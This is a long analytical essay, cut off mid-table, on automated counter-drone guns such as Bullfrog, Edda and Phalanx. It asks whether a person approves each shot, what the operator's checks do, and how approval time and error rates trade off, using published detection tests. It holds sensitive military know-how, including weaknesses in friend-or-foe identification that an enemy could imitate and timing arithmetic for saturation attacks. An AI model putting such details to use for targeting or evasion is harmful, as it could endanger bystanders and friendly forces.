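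These accounts leave out what the operator sees. It could be a magnified live picture, with time to check the drone's shape and look for a payload, or just a map marker labelled "drone". Even a good picture probably comes from the same cameras that the software uses, so a bird that the software mistakes for a drone may also look like one to the operator. The operator is more likely to improve the decision with outside information, such as a radio call that a friendly unit has just launched a drone. The operator can also consider what lies behind the target. Bullets that miss a drone may land kilometres away, and training a program to recognise drones doesn't give it information about a village beyond the ridge.

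On 20 July 2026 the company announced that the US Marine Corps had selected Bullfrog for the Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System (L-MADIS). Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026) distinguishes L-MADIS, which is carried on two Polaris all-terrain vehicles, from a larger system carried on two Joint Light Tactical Vehicles. One Polaris is for command and the other is for detecting and jamming drones. Bullfrog is for drones that jamming does not stop, including those that fly without a radio link, according to The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*.

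The first prototype contract is worth $6.2 million, according to TechSpot. TechSpot and Breaking Defense identify the weapon as the M240 version, but Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, could not confirm which version the Marines would get because the company did not answer questions from Janes, a defence publisher, before publication.

The Army and Navy already use Bullfrog, and the Pentagon's task force for buying counter-drone equipment has approved it, according to Defense News' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). In October 2025 the Army awarded $1.5 million to fit the turret to at least two types of combat vehicle. The company's chief executive, Michael Wior, told Roaten in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* that the plan was to choose the vehicles from five of the Army's most widely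 deployed types and hold a large live test with soldiers of the 1st Cavalry in October 2026. Special operations forces ordered Bullfrog for boats.

Cost explains much of the interest in these guns. The company claims that a kill can cost as little as $10, while some interceptor missiles cost about $4 million and the Iranian Shahed drones they shoot down cost about $35,000. The $10 figure excludes the turret, whose price the company would not disclose to Mathews. Even so, a low cost per kill gives armies a reason to put these guns on many vehicles, and each gun that needs human approval to fire needs someone available to give it.

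### Whether Bullfrog waits for a person

TechSpot's description and the button that Mathews reports both put the operator in the loop. The Firearm Blog also says that "a human operator authorizes every engagement", though it describes "autonomous or semi-autonomous modes".

Sengupta's Janes report, *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, describes another arrangement: "While the system is fully autonomous, a human remains on the loop." The gun would then shoot the drone down even if the operator did nothing.

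This one sentence is thin evidence that the gun fires unless somebody stops it. Sengupta attributes many of the gun's specifications to the company but doesn't attribute this sentence, which may repeat something the company said or be Sengupta's own summary. People also easily confuse "in the loop" with "on the loop", and Roaten's two reports for the same publisher use neither phrase.

The gun might instead have two settings, as the Phalanx does, so both descriptions could be correct. The Firearm Blog's mention of modes suggests this. But an "autonomous mode" could also mean that the turret searches the sky by itself, while in another mode the operator steers the camera. An operator could authorise every engagement in both modes.

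The company's wording has varied with the audience. In March 2025 it told Mathews that a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons would not affect it, because it was automating the aiming and humans were "still in full control". In a release about the special operations contract that September, Allen Control Systems (2025) called Bullfrog an "autonomous weapon system", and it used the same phrase when it announced the Marine Corps selection. Under the Pentagon's directive, that phrase would mean that the gun needs no approval for each target, but the company probably means only that the gun finds targets and aims itself. Calling the gun "autonomous" attracts buyers, while saying that humans have "full control" reassures people who worry about regulation.

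After the Marine Corps announcement, news coverage raised the possibility that Bullfrog could fire on people. The most specific statement came from a representative, who then told The Register that "robust software protections" keep the gun from engaging designated targets, human combatants among them, entirely by itself. TechSpot added the statement to its article as an update.

This is a denial that the gun fires unsupervised at either drones or people. According to the statement, the safeguard is in software, so the turret could presumably fire without a person if the program allowed it. The statement leaves unclear who can change the program. A unit in the field has an unused automatic mode if a commander can change the program from a menu, but not if only the company can.

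The armed forces have said less than the company. Neither Defense News nor Roaten quotes a Marine on who permits fire, and the Army's public language on the general question is also loose. In the U.S. Army's *Remote lethality*, Robert Testa, who led technical work on remote weapons at Picatinny Arsenal, favours "supervised autonomy" as a balance between total human control and robots that think for themselves. The term could describe either arrangement. In October 2024 Doug Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, divided counter-drone defence into three parts. A force has to detect the drone, "figure out what to do", and have a weapon that can act "if you're allowed". In *For Replicator 2, Army wants AI-enabled counter-drone tech*, Albon (2024) reported that Bush wanted AI to help most with the second part. AI would then advise on the decision, while someone else would give permission.

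On balance, the evidence suggests that the guns in American service keep a human in the loop. The company has said so to several outlets, and its most recent statement is specific enough that the company would be embarrassed if it proved false. The evidence is weaker for the guns going to South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The November announcement of that contract covered operator training, technical help and maintenance but did not give the number of guns. A foreign customer might ask for different settings. The only precedent in the public record suggests that buyers are cautious, since DoDAAM said that all buyers of its Super aEgis II, including sites in the Emirates, wanted human confirmation before firing.

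### How much one press of the button covers

An engagement has no fixed size, so a rule that a person approves "every engagement" doesn't specify how much firing one approval covers. TechSpot writes that a person authorises "each shot", which can't be literally true of a gun firing 14 rounds a second. One approval covers at least a burst, and may also cover the corrections and further bursts needed to bring down the same drone. In footage that Defense News describes, the barrel points at a drone, adjusts, fires and then shifts slightly to aim again, with nobody's finger near a trigger. The footage cannot show whether somebody at a console pressed a button before each burst.

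The question matters more when several drones arrive at once. At one Army exercise, the company counted seven drones destroyed out of seven in range. A crew facing seven drones could approve each target separately, or view the whole group on the screen and approve it with one press. Under the Pentagon's definition of a "specific target group", that single approval could still count as a person selecting the targets. If an eighth drone then appeared and the gun fired at it without another approval, the weapon would have selected that target by itself.

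The short time available pushes crews towards the single press. If seven drones arrive together at 100 kilometres an hour and the gun can reach them at 800 metres, the crew has 29 seconds for all of them, or about four seconds each. The gun needs part of that time to swing round and fire. An operator who takes two seconds over each approval uses almost half of the 29 seconds.

### Edda and Smart Shooter

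Edda, a turret from another Austin company, 9 Mothers, leaves even less time. It fires a shotgun and weighs about 23 kilograms. In a live-fire exercise at Fort Bragg on 18 August 2026, the Army tested it mounted on self-driving Ford pickup trucks meant to clear a path through obstacles ahead of soldiers. According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware (2026), it engages drones at least seven inches across at distances of 10 to 100 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses that range in just over three seconds.

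The turret first detects a drone by its sound, and a camera then locks on. If the microphones pick up the drone well beyond 100 metres, an operator could approve the target before it comes into range and leave the gun to fire at the right moment. If they pick it up late, approving each drone becomes impractical, and the gun must either run in an automatic mode or often fire too late.

Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* calls Edda "autonomous" and reports that the Pentagon and its agencies are testing it against swarms. The suppliers claim a cost starting at $7 per target. Russell Smith, the chief executive of 9 Mothers, said it had completed "a large number" of tests but could not give details. None of this establishes who permits Edda to fire, and the word "autonomous" is not enough to settle the question, because Allen Control Systems uses it freely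 for a gun that reportedly waits for approval.

Because nobody is aboard the truck, any approval to fire has to come from elsewhere, most likely by radio. Tom's Hardware reports that detecting drones by sound makes the truck harder to find, presumably because microphones, unlike radar, emit nothing. A radio link carrying video to an operator would make the truck somewhat easier to find, and an enemy could jam the link.

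Smart Shooter, the Israeli company whose turret the army mounted in Hebron, also makes rifle sights, sold under the name SMASH. With these sights, it is much clearer what the person does and what the machine does. The shooter points the rifle, picks a target in the sight and locks on to it, then squeezes the trigger and holds it. The sight tracks the target and releases the shot when its computer predicts a hit. The computer determines when the rifle fires, but the shooter has chosen the target and can cancel by letting go of the trigger. To fire at a second drone, the shooter has to point the rifle and lock on again, so each approval covers one target.

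The rifle has no motor, so a shooter has to aim it even if no rule requires one. Mounting the same kind of sight on a motorised turret removes this physical safeguard. A remote operator can still choose each target and permit each shot, and the Israeli army described the Hebron turret as remotely controlled. But the machinery can point the gun by itself, so human approval of each shot depends on design and orders, as it does with Bullfrog.

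### From drones to people

Allen Control Systems has published footage of its Bullfrog gun switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, TechSpot reports. The company has confirmed that the gun can identify and target people, but says it cannot engage them without human oversight. Its September 2025 release had already promised "precise engagements at any target".

The hardware for shooting at drones is almost the same as the hardware for shooting at people. The M240 is an infantry machine gun, and on the turret it has an effective range of 800 metres, the same as the K3 on Samsung's border sentry. A person on foot is in some ways easier to aim at than a small drone, because the person is larger and much slower. A person can be harder to find, however, because people take cover and the ground has bushes, walls, animals and warm rocks, while the sky is a plain background.

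A designer could fit a mechanical stop to keep the barrel from pointing low enough to hit anybody. On a vehicle, this would greatly reduce protection against drones, because attack drones often skim the ground, and a truck on a slope may have to fire below its own horizontal to hit one in the valley. A gun that can aim that low can also hit a person standing there.

The remaining barriers are the software, the orders and the operator. Software can ignore human shapes, or show them to the operator without offering them as targets. The company's statement implies that Bullfrog does offer people as targets, subject to approval. Orders can restrict a unit to firing at aircraft. Software and orders are both easier to change than a gun mount, and a unit under attack from infantry would have a strong reason to change them.

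The Phalanx followed a similar path. The Navy bought it to stop missiles, and a camera later made it useful against small boats with people in them. In its original role, its speed test excluded most things a crew would not want to hit, such as fishing boats, which are much slower than missiles. A counter-drone gun cannot rely on speed because a quadcopter can hover. The gun has to recognise a drone by its appearance, sound or radar reflection, and a program that sorts objects by appearance can also learn to recognise people.

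The biggest difference between using the gun against drones and using it against people is the judgement the operator has to make. Against drones, the operator mainly has to decide whether the object is a hostile drone, and a mistake may mean shooting down a friendly drone or, much worse, a helicopter with its crew. Against people, the operator has the harder task, familiar to border guards, of judging who someone is and what they intend. Accurate approvals against drones would therefore be weak evidence that the same operator, console and time limit would work against people. Even so, an army that buys the gun to shoot down drones could already own everything it needs to try using it against people.

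### The systems side by side

The table lists these weapons by the human role that the published accounts support. Bullfrog has two rows because its descriptions conflict.

| System | Who picks the target | Who permits fire | Can one approval cover several targets? | Is there an automatic firing mode? | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx at sea, automatic mode | Computer, by course and speed | Crew, by switching the mode on | Yes, all that pass the tests | Yes | On the loop |
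| Phalanx at sea, manual mode | Computer recommends | Operator, who fires the gun | Not stated | Available by changing mode | In the loop |
| Phalanx on land, as used in 2009 | Radar and computer propose | Operations cell, with a last check at the gun | Not stated | The equipment is capable of it | In the loop |
| Bullfrog, in most accounts | Software proposes | Operator, by pressing a button | Not stated | Disputed | In the loop |
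| Bullfrog, in the export report | Software | Nobody for each target, if "on the loop" is accurate | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication | On the loop |
| Edda | Software, by sound and then camera | Not stated | Not stated | Called "autonomous", without a definition | Unknown |
| Smart Shooter rifle sight | Shooter | Shooter, by holding the trigger | No | No | In the loop |
| Smart Shooter turret in Hebron | Remote operator | Remote operator | Not stated | Not stated | In the loop |

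Several of the gaps are in the column on multiple targets, where a maker has little reason to be precise. A promise that a human approves every engagement reassures the public most if people imagine someone making a decision about a single drone. A buyer worried about swarms may hope the promise allows a quicker process.

A maker can demonstrate that its gun is able to wait for approval, but the demonstration cannot prove that the gun has no other mode. A general product description cannot establish how a particular customer has configured the gun, or what the gun does when the link to the operator fails. An independent tester could learn a lot in an afternoon by flying a target drone into range while the operator keeps both hands off the console, then repeating the flight with the link cut. The tester would then send in three drones, have the operator approve firing at only the first, and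 count how many the gun shot at.

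## What would have to change technically to drop the approval step

Removing the approval step takes little engineering, but replacing what the operator does before approving a shot takes much more. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016), Scharre divides the human part of an engagement into three roles. The essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to hit, the moral agent judges whether the target justifies the harm, and the fail-safe intervenes when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

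On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo air campaign, the crew of an American F-15E filled all three roles within seconds. They had launched a camera-guided bomb at a suspected Serbian radar, and the weapons officer was steering it by the picture. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A satellite-guided bomb, which nobody steers, would probably have continued to its target and hit the church.

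Sentry and counter-drone guns can track and aim automatically, which replaces most of the operator's essential role. The person who approves fire still has up to six jobs, and a gun that fires without approval needs another way to do each one.

### The approving person's six jobs

The operator checks that the on-screen label identifies the object correctly. To replace this check, software would need to recognise targets reliably in bad weather, at odd angles and under whatever disguise an enemy chooses. It would also need the operator's outside information in a machine-readable form that somebody keeps up to date.

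The operator also looks for bystanders and friendly forces. Engineers have automated more of the search for friendly forces. The American system that aims the land-based Phalanx at rockets and mortar bombs automatically draws a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft, and Scharre's CNAS study rates this as more precise and reliable than human tracking. A person still checks each target, because the sector protects only aircraft that the system has recognised as friendly. No such database covers bystanders on the ground, so the software would have to find them by camera, including those behind the target, where bullets that miss will land.

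Friendly drones are harder to protect than friendly aeroplanes because they are small, numerous and often the same model as the enemy's. Having them cross the front line only at agreed points would partly solve this. But Casey (2025), an American armour officer who argues for automatic counter-drone guns in *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy*, warns that an enemy who watches such a point can send attack drones through it. Casey therefore wants at least five return points, used in an order that changes daily. A gun without an approving operator would depend on every unit having the current schedule of return points.

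Judging intent may be the hardest of the operator's jobs to automate. A man firing a rifle may seem hostile until someone looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), a paper for arms-control talks, uses this example to warn about people who decide too fast, but it applies at least as well to a camera pointed only at the man. A machine would need a rule that infers intent from behaviour, such as crossing a line or ignoring a challenge. The Phalanx has a workable rule of this kind for missiles, based on course and speed, but those don't distinguish a hostile person from a frightened one.

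The operator then weighs the consequences of firing. The law of war forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes this test as weighing the threat against the risks of the response in the current situation, usually with some human control. A program could estimate the threat and the risks, but someone would still have to decide in advance how much risk to bystanders a given threat justifies.

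Even a correct legal rule might not produce the decision a person would make. Scharre believes a robot programmed to follow the laws of war would have shot a little girl whom the soldiers there did not shoot, according to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. He asked how anyone would begin to write down the difference between legal and right in advance.

An operator who approves targets one at a time can also stop a mistake before the gun repeats it. Scharre compares this to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange. It would be easy to make the gun pause after a fixed number of engagements until an operator tells it to continue. Automatically detecting that the last target was friendly would be harder, because the sensors that led to the mistake will usually report a success.

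The last job, answering for the result, has no technical substitute, though a detailed log would help investigators find the person responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to the UN treaty on conventional weapons have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines.

### Deletion, veto and advance authorisation

A designer or an army can drop the approval step by deleting it, by letting the gun fire unless the operator vetoes the shot (putting the operator "on the loop"), or by having a commander authorise fire in advance.

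| Job | Approval deleted | Approval becomes a veto | Approval given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity | Software | Supervisor, if there is time | Software, within the permitted class |
| Notice bystanders and friendly forces | Software | Supervisor, if there is time | Commander for those expected, software for later arrivals |
| Judge intent | A preset rule | Supervisor, but doubt means fire | Commander presumes it for the whole class |
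| Weigh the consequences | A preset rule | Supervisor, if there is time | Commander, for a typical case |
| Stop a mistake | Automatic limits | Supervisor, perhaps after the first burst | Nobody, unless someone also supervises |
| Answer for the result | Unclear | Supervisor on paper | Commander |

Without the approval step, all six jobs would fall to software or to people who acted long before the engagement. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* raises the possibility of certifying a weapon before use instead of controlling it during use. Certification could cover recognition and automatic limits quite well, because testers can measure both. It would cover consequences much less well, because they depend on who is near the target at the time.

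Casey's article illustrates the veto with a fictional sergeant, who sees the gun swing towards some drones and has an override button within reach. The sergeant wonders whether the drones are friendly, works out from the map that friendly drones should not be there, and is still unsure what to do when the gun opens fire. Casey tells the story in favour of such guns, and the drones turn out to be hostile. If they had been friendly, the gun would still have destroyed them while the sergeant hesitated.

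Sharkey rejects the veto partly for this reason, arguing that letting an attack go ahead unless someone intervenes undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. Sharkey also rejects ordinary approval of a target the machine has picked, because of automation bias. Ideally, Sharkey wants a person to deliberate about the target before starting any attack, and accepts choosing from a machine's list only if there is time to deliberate. By this standard, most of the guns now described as having a human in the loop already fail. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, is more permissive, arguing that some weapons with a human on the loop may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions, but that those with nobody on the loop should be banned.

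A veto also needs a working communications link. Scharre describes three ways an uncrewed system could behave when it loses contact. A "fail-safe" system attacks only targets that people have already authorised. A "fail-dangerous" system may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" system may attack targets that nobody has approved.

With advance authorisation, a person still decides whether to permit fire, but with less information. A commander who has closed the airspace over a base can reasonably permit fire at any small drone above it for ten minutes. Permission for a whole month would also allow fire at a delivery drone that strayed in days later. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment. A commander can write limits on the first two into an order.

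Of the three routes, this one probably fits current diplomacy best. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, points out that the main international policy talks call for human judgement when a force deploys a weapon, or before, but not necessarily at each shot. The commander can then answer for the order, but not for having looked at the particular person or drone that the gun hit.

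### How many seconds an approval costs

The usual reason for dropping approval is lack of time, and simple arithmetic shows when that holds. In an illustrative case, a gun can hit drones up to 800 metres away, and several drones fly straight at it together. The operator takes 4 seconds to approve firing at each drone, and the gun takes 2 seconds to shoot it down.

A drone flying at 50 metres per second crosses the gun's 800-metre range in 16 seconds, and one flying at 150 metres per second crosses it in about 5. If nobody detects the drones until they come into range, and approving and firing takes 6 seconds per drone, one operator can stop two of the slower drones but none of the faster ones. Without the approval step, the gun could shoot down eight of the slower drones or two of the faster ones.

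If a sensor instead detects the drones at 2,000 metres, the slower ones need 24 seconds to come into range, long enough for the operator to approve firing on six. The operator can approve the seventh and eighth while the gun is shooting at the others.

| Drone speed | Detection distance | Shot down with approval | Shot down by the gun alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 800 m | 2, or 3 if the operator approves during firing | 8 |
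| 150 m/s | 800 m | 0 | 2 |
| 50 m/s | 2,000 m | 8 | 8 |
| 150 m/s | 2,000 m | 2 | 2 |

In these examples, if drones are detected early, the approval step doesn't reduce the number the gun can stop, because its rate of fire sets the limit. A ninth slow drone gets through whether or not a person has to approve firing. For the slower drones, detection at 1,700 metres would be early enough. The case for removing approval therefore depends on speed, how far away the defenders can detect drones, and how many come at once.

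Four seconds may be too short for a real decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) estimates that a person needs at least three seconds or so for even minimal awareness of a situation, with useful gains up to about seven. Some of the evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so it may not apply well to gunners. If approval takes seven seconds, the operator with early detection stops five of the eight slow drones. *Hands on the Trigger* urges Congress to require at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, but the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include many counter-drone guns.

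An army could shorten approvals without removing them. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, many counter-drone operators have radio detections on one screen, radar tracks on another and video on a third, and must match them up mentally. Combining the three on one screen would save seconds on every target. Placing sensors better would also save time, since hills and network delays often cause a system that worked on a test range to fail elsewhere.

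Casey, however, argues against radar for front-line units because it works like a spotlight, visible to an enemy from much further away than its user can see. Casey prefers cameras and thermal sights, which emit nothing. These usually detect small drones later than radar does, so a unit that switches off its radar to hide may lose the seconds its operators need to approve a shot.

### The argument from saturation

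The strongest case for a gun that fires without approval is a saturation attack. In *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy*, Casey writes that even highly skilled crews would struggle against dozens of drones moving at 10 to 50 miles an hour, which is not fast. At 50 miles an hour, a drone takes about 36 seconds to cross 800 metres. On the same illustrative timings, and without early detection, a gun that needs an operator's approval could stop five drones one after another. A gun firing on its own could stop 17, still fewer than the dozens Casey describes. Casey's solution also needs every gun in the company to share targets and fire together.

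US officials have made this argument for years. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office discussed the possibility that defeating a swarm might one day require faster decisions than one person can make, according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was blunter in 2026, asking who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep on their base, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Pirate Wires reports a version of his question in which hundreds of drones arrive at night.

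If 200 drones attack at 50 metres per second and the base uses guns instead of a laser, it needs 25 guns that fire without approval. If an operator must approve firing, the base needs 100 guns and 100 operators when it detects the drones at 800 metres, but only 25 of each when it detects them at 2,000 metres. So a base with good sensors and enough staff could keep the approval step even in Michael's scenario. But few bases could keep 25 gunners awake at their screens every night for an attack that may never come, and this staffing problem seems a better argument for automation than human reaction time.

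Defenders can also reduce the number of drones that reach the guns. According to Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026), a 2026 handbook from the US military's counter-drone task force treats shooting as the least preferred option, after measures such as concealment and disruption. The guns would then mainly have to shoot drones that jamming cannot stop.

By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries already have defensive weapons with a mode that fires without waiting for approval, mainly because too many threats could arrive at once for a person to approve each shot. Scharre notes that these weapons defend crewed ships, bases and vehicles, target objects rather than people, and have people nearby who can physically switch them off. A remotely operated gun on an uncrewed truck meets only some of those conditions. Scharre also thinks that in many future cases a person could keep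 authorising targets with little delay, because the machine does the aiming.

### How many mistakes an approval prevents

The comparison must cover wrongful engagements as well as time. The number of wrongful engagements is the number of harmless objects the gun observes, times the share of them that the software labels as targets (the false-alarm rate), times the share of those false alarms that a person approves.

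Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a gun observes 10,000 harmless objects over some months and wrongly labels 1% of them as threats. If it fires at every alarm, it fires on 100 harmless objects. If a person reviews each alarm and approves only a tenth of the false ones, it fires on 10. If the person approves every alarm, as the experiments on automation bias suggest can happen, the approval step prevents none of these errors and still adds four seconds before each shot.

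Real targets are usually far rarer than harmless objects, so even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose the software raises 100 false alarms over several months and detects 95% of the ten real intruders that come in that time. That gives 9.5 real alarms on average, so only about 9% of all alarms are real.

When more than nine in ten alarms are false, an operator may start refusing real ones, which is the main drawback of approval apart from delay. If the operator wrongly refuses a tenth of the real alarms, about one more intruder gets through, but approval prevents 90 wrongful engagements. That trade is a bad one only if letting an intruder through does more harm than about 95 wrongful engagements. This could be true if the intruder is an armed drone heading for a barracks and the false alarms are crows, but it is very hard to believe if the false alarms are farmers. Commercial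 UAV News' *The Rising Threat Landscape* describes the middle case, in which defenders may either mistake a delivery drone for a threat or fail to stop an armed one.

On the same figures, a machine alone would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, ten times lower, while still detecting at least 86% of intruders, to match the operator and machine together. According to Department of Homeland Security slides on counter-drone equipment, some systems report birds and commercial aeroplanes as well as drones, depending on how their thresholds are set. A stricter threshold removes some of those reports but tends to lose some real drones too, so it would not necessarily meet both targets. Tests of recognition software show that present systems fall short of these figures.

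Very low error rates can still produce deaths when there are enough chances for error. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 60 Patriot air-defence missile batteries operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties overhead. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone.

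Average error rates also hide how machine errors cluster. Scharre points out that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake, while identical weapons can all fail in the same way at once. A false-alarm rate of 1% could mean that the guns misidentify one in a hundred of every kind of object, or that every gun in the army treats one type of friendly helicopter as hostile and makes no other errors. An operator who recognised the helicopter could stop the second kind of error more easily, because it would be the same each time.

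A swarm changes the calculation in favour of automatic fire. Suppose that during a ten-minute attack the gun observes 50 hostile drones and 20 harmless objects. At the same rates, it raises 47.5 real alarms and 0.2 false ones, so more than 99% of alarms are real and an operator has almost nothing to correct. This supports a short advance authorisation that lasts only as long as the attack. It gives much less support to leaving the gun in automatic mode during the quiet months before and after, when most of the harmless objects go past.

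The 20 harmless objects might also be the unit's own drones, returning during the attack. The software would have much more trouble with those than with birds. If it mislabelled half of them, the gun would shoot down ten friendly drones in ten minutes. A commander might accept that loss because drones are cheap, but probably wouldn't accept the same error rate if one of the 20 were a medical helicopter.

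Michael and Anthropic, the AI company whose contract with the Pentagon broke down in 2026, focused on different parts of this calculation. Michael's examples were about time, with 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile or a swarm over a sleeping base. Anthropic's objection was about errors, because leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Michael did address errors in the missile case, calling automatic fire low-risk because the target is in space. The software has few harmless objects to avoid hitting there, but it would have thousands to avoid if it controlled a gun beside a road.

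## Tests of whether machines can recognise the right target

The easiest recognition task for an automated gun is telling a drone from a bird. Telling a hostile drone from a friendly one is harder, since both may be the same model. The hardest is telling a person whom soldiers may lawfully attack from one whom they may not. Most published error rates concern drones and birds.

### Drones and birds

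Detection software gives each object in a picture a confidence score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed drones, so either error rate is of little use without the other.

Thermal cameras let counter-drone guns work at night. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested seven versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast image-recognition programs, on public collections of thermal video. The best combination of program and training data still missed over 40% of drones. It missed more when the drone covered only a few pixels, had buildings behind it, or was about as warm as its background. The choice of training pictures affected the results more than how new or large the program was, so upgrading the program may not help much.

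The 40% figure probably overstates how often the software would miss a drone when used on a gun. The test scored each frame separately, while a camera might deliver 25 frames a second. If misses were independent, the software would miss the same drone in five successive frames only 1% of the time. But a drone missed because it is in front of a warm wall is usually still there in the next frame. A gun might therefore detect most drones in a fraction of a second but miss a few until they were very close.

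The detector in *UAV-DETR* (2026) usually distinguishes birds from drones, but it sometimes mislabels a bird with a very similar shape flying near real drones, especially at low resolution. It also misses small drones against detailed building fronts.

Radar can pick out a drone by the flicker that spinning propellers add to its echo. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) reports that, in an urban test, such a system found 87% of drones and 81% of its drone labels were correct. With a clear view, the radar detected the smallest drone model 60% of the time and the easiest one 97%. It still detected the easiest one 95% of the time when something blocked the view.

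If the test had only two categories, drone and not drone, those figures imply that the radar wrongly labelled about 15% of the non-drone samples as drones. About four in ten samples were drones, which made its alarms look fairly trustworthy. At a site where one object in a hundred was a drone, about 6% of the alarms would be real.

Field trials use real guns but usually reveal less about errors. At Project Convergence Capstone 5, a US Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in early 2025, the Bullfrog turret destroyed all seven drones that came within range. An Army captain adjudicated the kills, according to Defense and Munitions, a trade magazine that carried the maker's account. That makes the score better evidence than the company's word alone, but seven drones is a small sample. A gun with a 65% chance of stopping each drone would stop all seven about one time in twenty. The score also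 leaves out any drones that stayed out of range. The company said the exercise would help it improve performance in low light, which suggests the gun did less well in those conditions.

NextGen Defense, a military news site, puts Bullfrog's reported false-negative rate, the share of drones it misses, at less than 2%. This is hard to compare with the 40% from the thermal test, because the company might count a drone as detected if the software noticed it at any point during the drone's approach, and the drones might have been close, in clear weather and against open sky. To support a figure below 2% with reasonable confidence, a tester would need to see the system detect about 150 drones in a row under the conditions the claim is meant to cover.

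The results do not include a false-alarm rate. A program that labelled everything in the sky a drone would never miss one, so its false-negative rate would be zero. Bullfrog could have scored seven out of seven at Fort Irwin while also flagging birds and a friendly quadcopter as targets. If an operator rejected those targets, a count of kills would not show the errors. False alarms are a nuisance when the gun waits for approval, but without that step it would fire its machine gun at each one.

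### Friendly and hostile drones

A gun that recognised drones perfectly could still fire at friendly ones. If half the drones above a unit were its own, a gun that fired at every drone would be wrong half the time. The thermal programs that Lenhard, Kels and Koch tested learned a single category, "drone", so they could not label a drone as friendly.

Crewed military aircraft identify themselves to friendly forces through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A transmitter on the ground or a ship sends a coded radio signal, and a device on the aircraft returns a coded reply. Encryption makes the reply hard for an enemy to fake. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists IFF and the higher speed of military aircraft among the reasons why many weapons aimed at machines can be used without hard choices between military and civilian targets.

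A valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the IFF device may have failed, the crew may have loaded the wrong code, and civilian aircraft don't carry the military codes. IFF can therefore be used safely to stop a gun from firing, but not as the only basis for firing.

Small drones often carry no identification friend-or-foe (IFF) transponder. It adds weight, drains the battery, and may cost more than a drone that a unit expects to lose within days. Its radio replies could help an enemy find the drone. Drones also often crash behind enemy lines, where the enemy could recover the codes. If hundreds of drones replied at once, their signals could interfere with one another. Some countries require civilian drones to broadcast an identity, but an enemy could copy an unencrypted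 broadcast.

The alternative ways to identify friendly drones all have weaknesses. Friendly drones could report their positions to a shared map, but jamming can cut the link. A radio sensor could be trained to recognise the control signals that friendly drones use, but it would miss a friendly drone flying without a link. Coloured tape or painted markings are hard to see at several hundred metres and easy to imitate. A visible bomb doesn't show that a drone is hostile, since the gun's own side may also be sending out armed drones.

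A designer could combine these methods and have the gun hold fire whenever any of them indicated a friendly drone. That would reduce friendly losses, but an enemy who learned to imitate the least secure signal could then fly drones past the gun. Published error rates for this trade-off are hard to find, and armed forces have good reason to keep them secret.

### Whom a soldier may lawfully attack

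The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy combatants. It protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also protects enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, who have been captured, or who can't defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. A gun guarding a fence would have to make these distinctions from a distance, often at night.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that machines can do much of the work of recognising the right target. It says software can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. A machine does not have to guess whether soldiers intend to surrender, because the law requires them to express it clearly, for example by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, or by waving a white flag. The article notes that some weapons already recognise such gestures, as the SGR-A1 was meant to do. Soldiers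 may also surrender by calling out, which a gun without a microphone would not detect.

The article is more cautious about weapons and injuries. Its thought experiment involves an armed quadcopter that recognises uniforms with high reliability but weapons with only medium reliability. The drone mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and its user expects it to target three to five civilian staff in an enemy headquarters. Those numbers are invented, but the article treats this kind of mistake as realistic even though it defends autonomous weapons.

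Injury is probably harder to recognise than surrender because it has no standard gesture. The legal test is whether the person can still fight, which may not be visible. A soldier lying still beside a rifle could be unconscious or taking aim, and the two can look the same on a thermal camera.

Even perfect recognition of weapons would leave the legal question open. The examples below apply the law as the article describes it.

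| What the camera shows | Likely label | May soldiers attack this person? |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier in enemy uniform carrying a rifle | Armed person | Usually yes |
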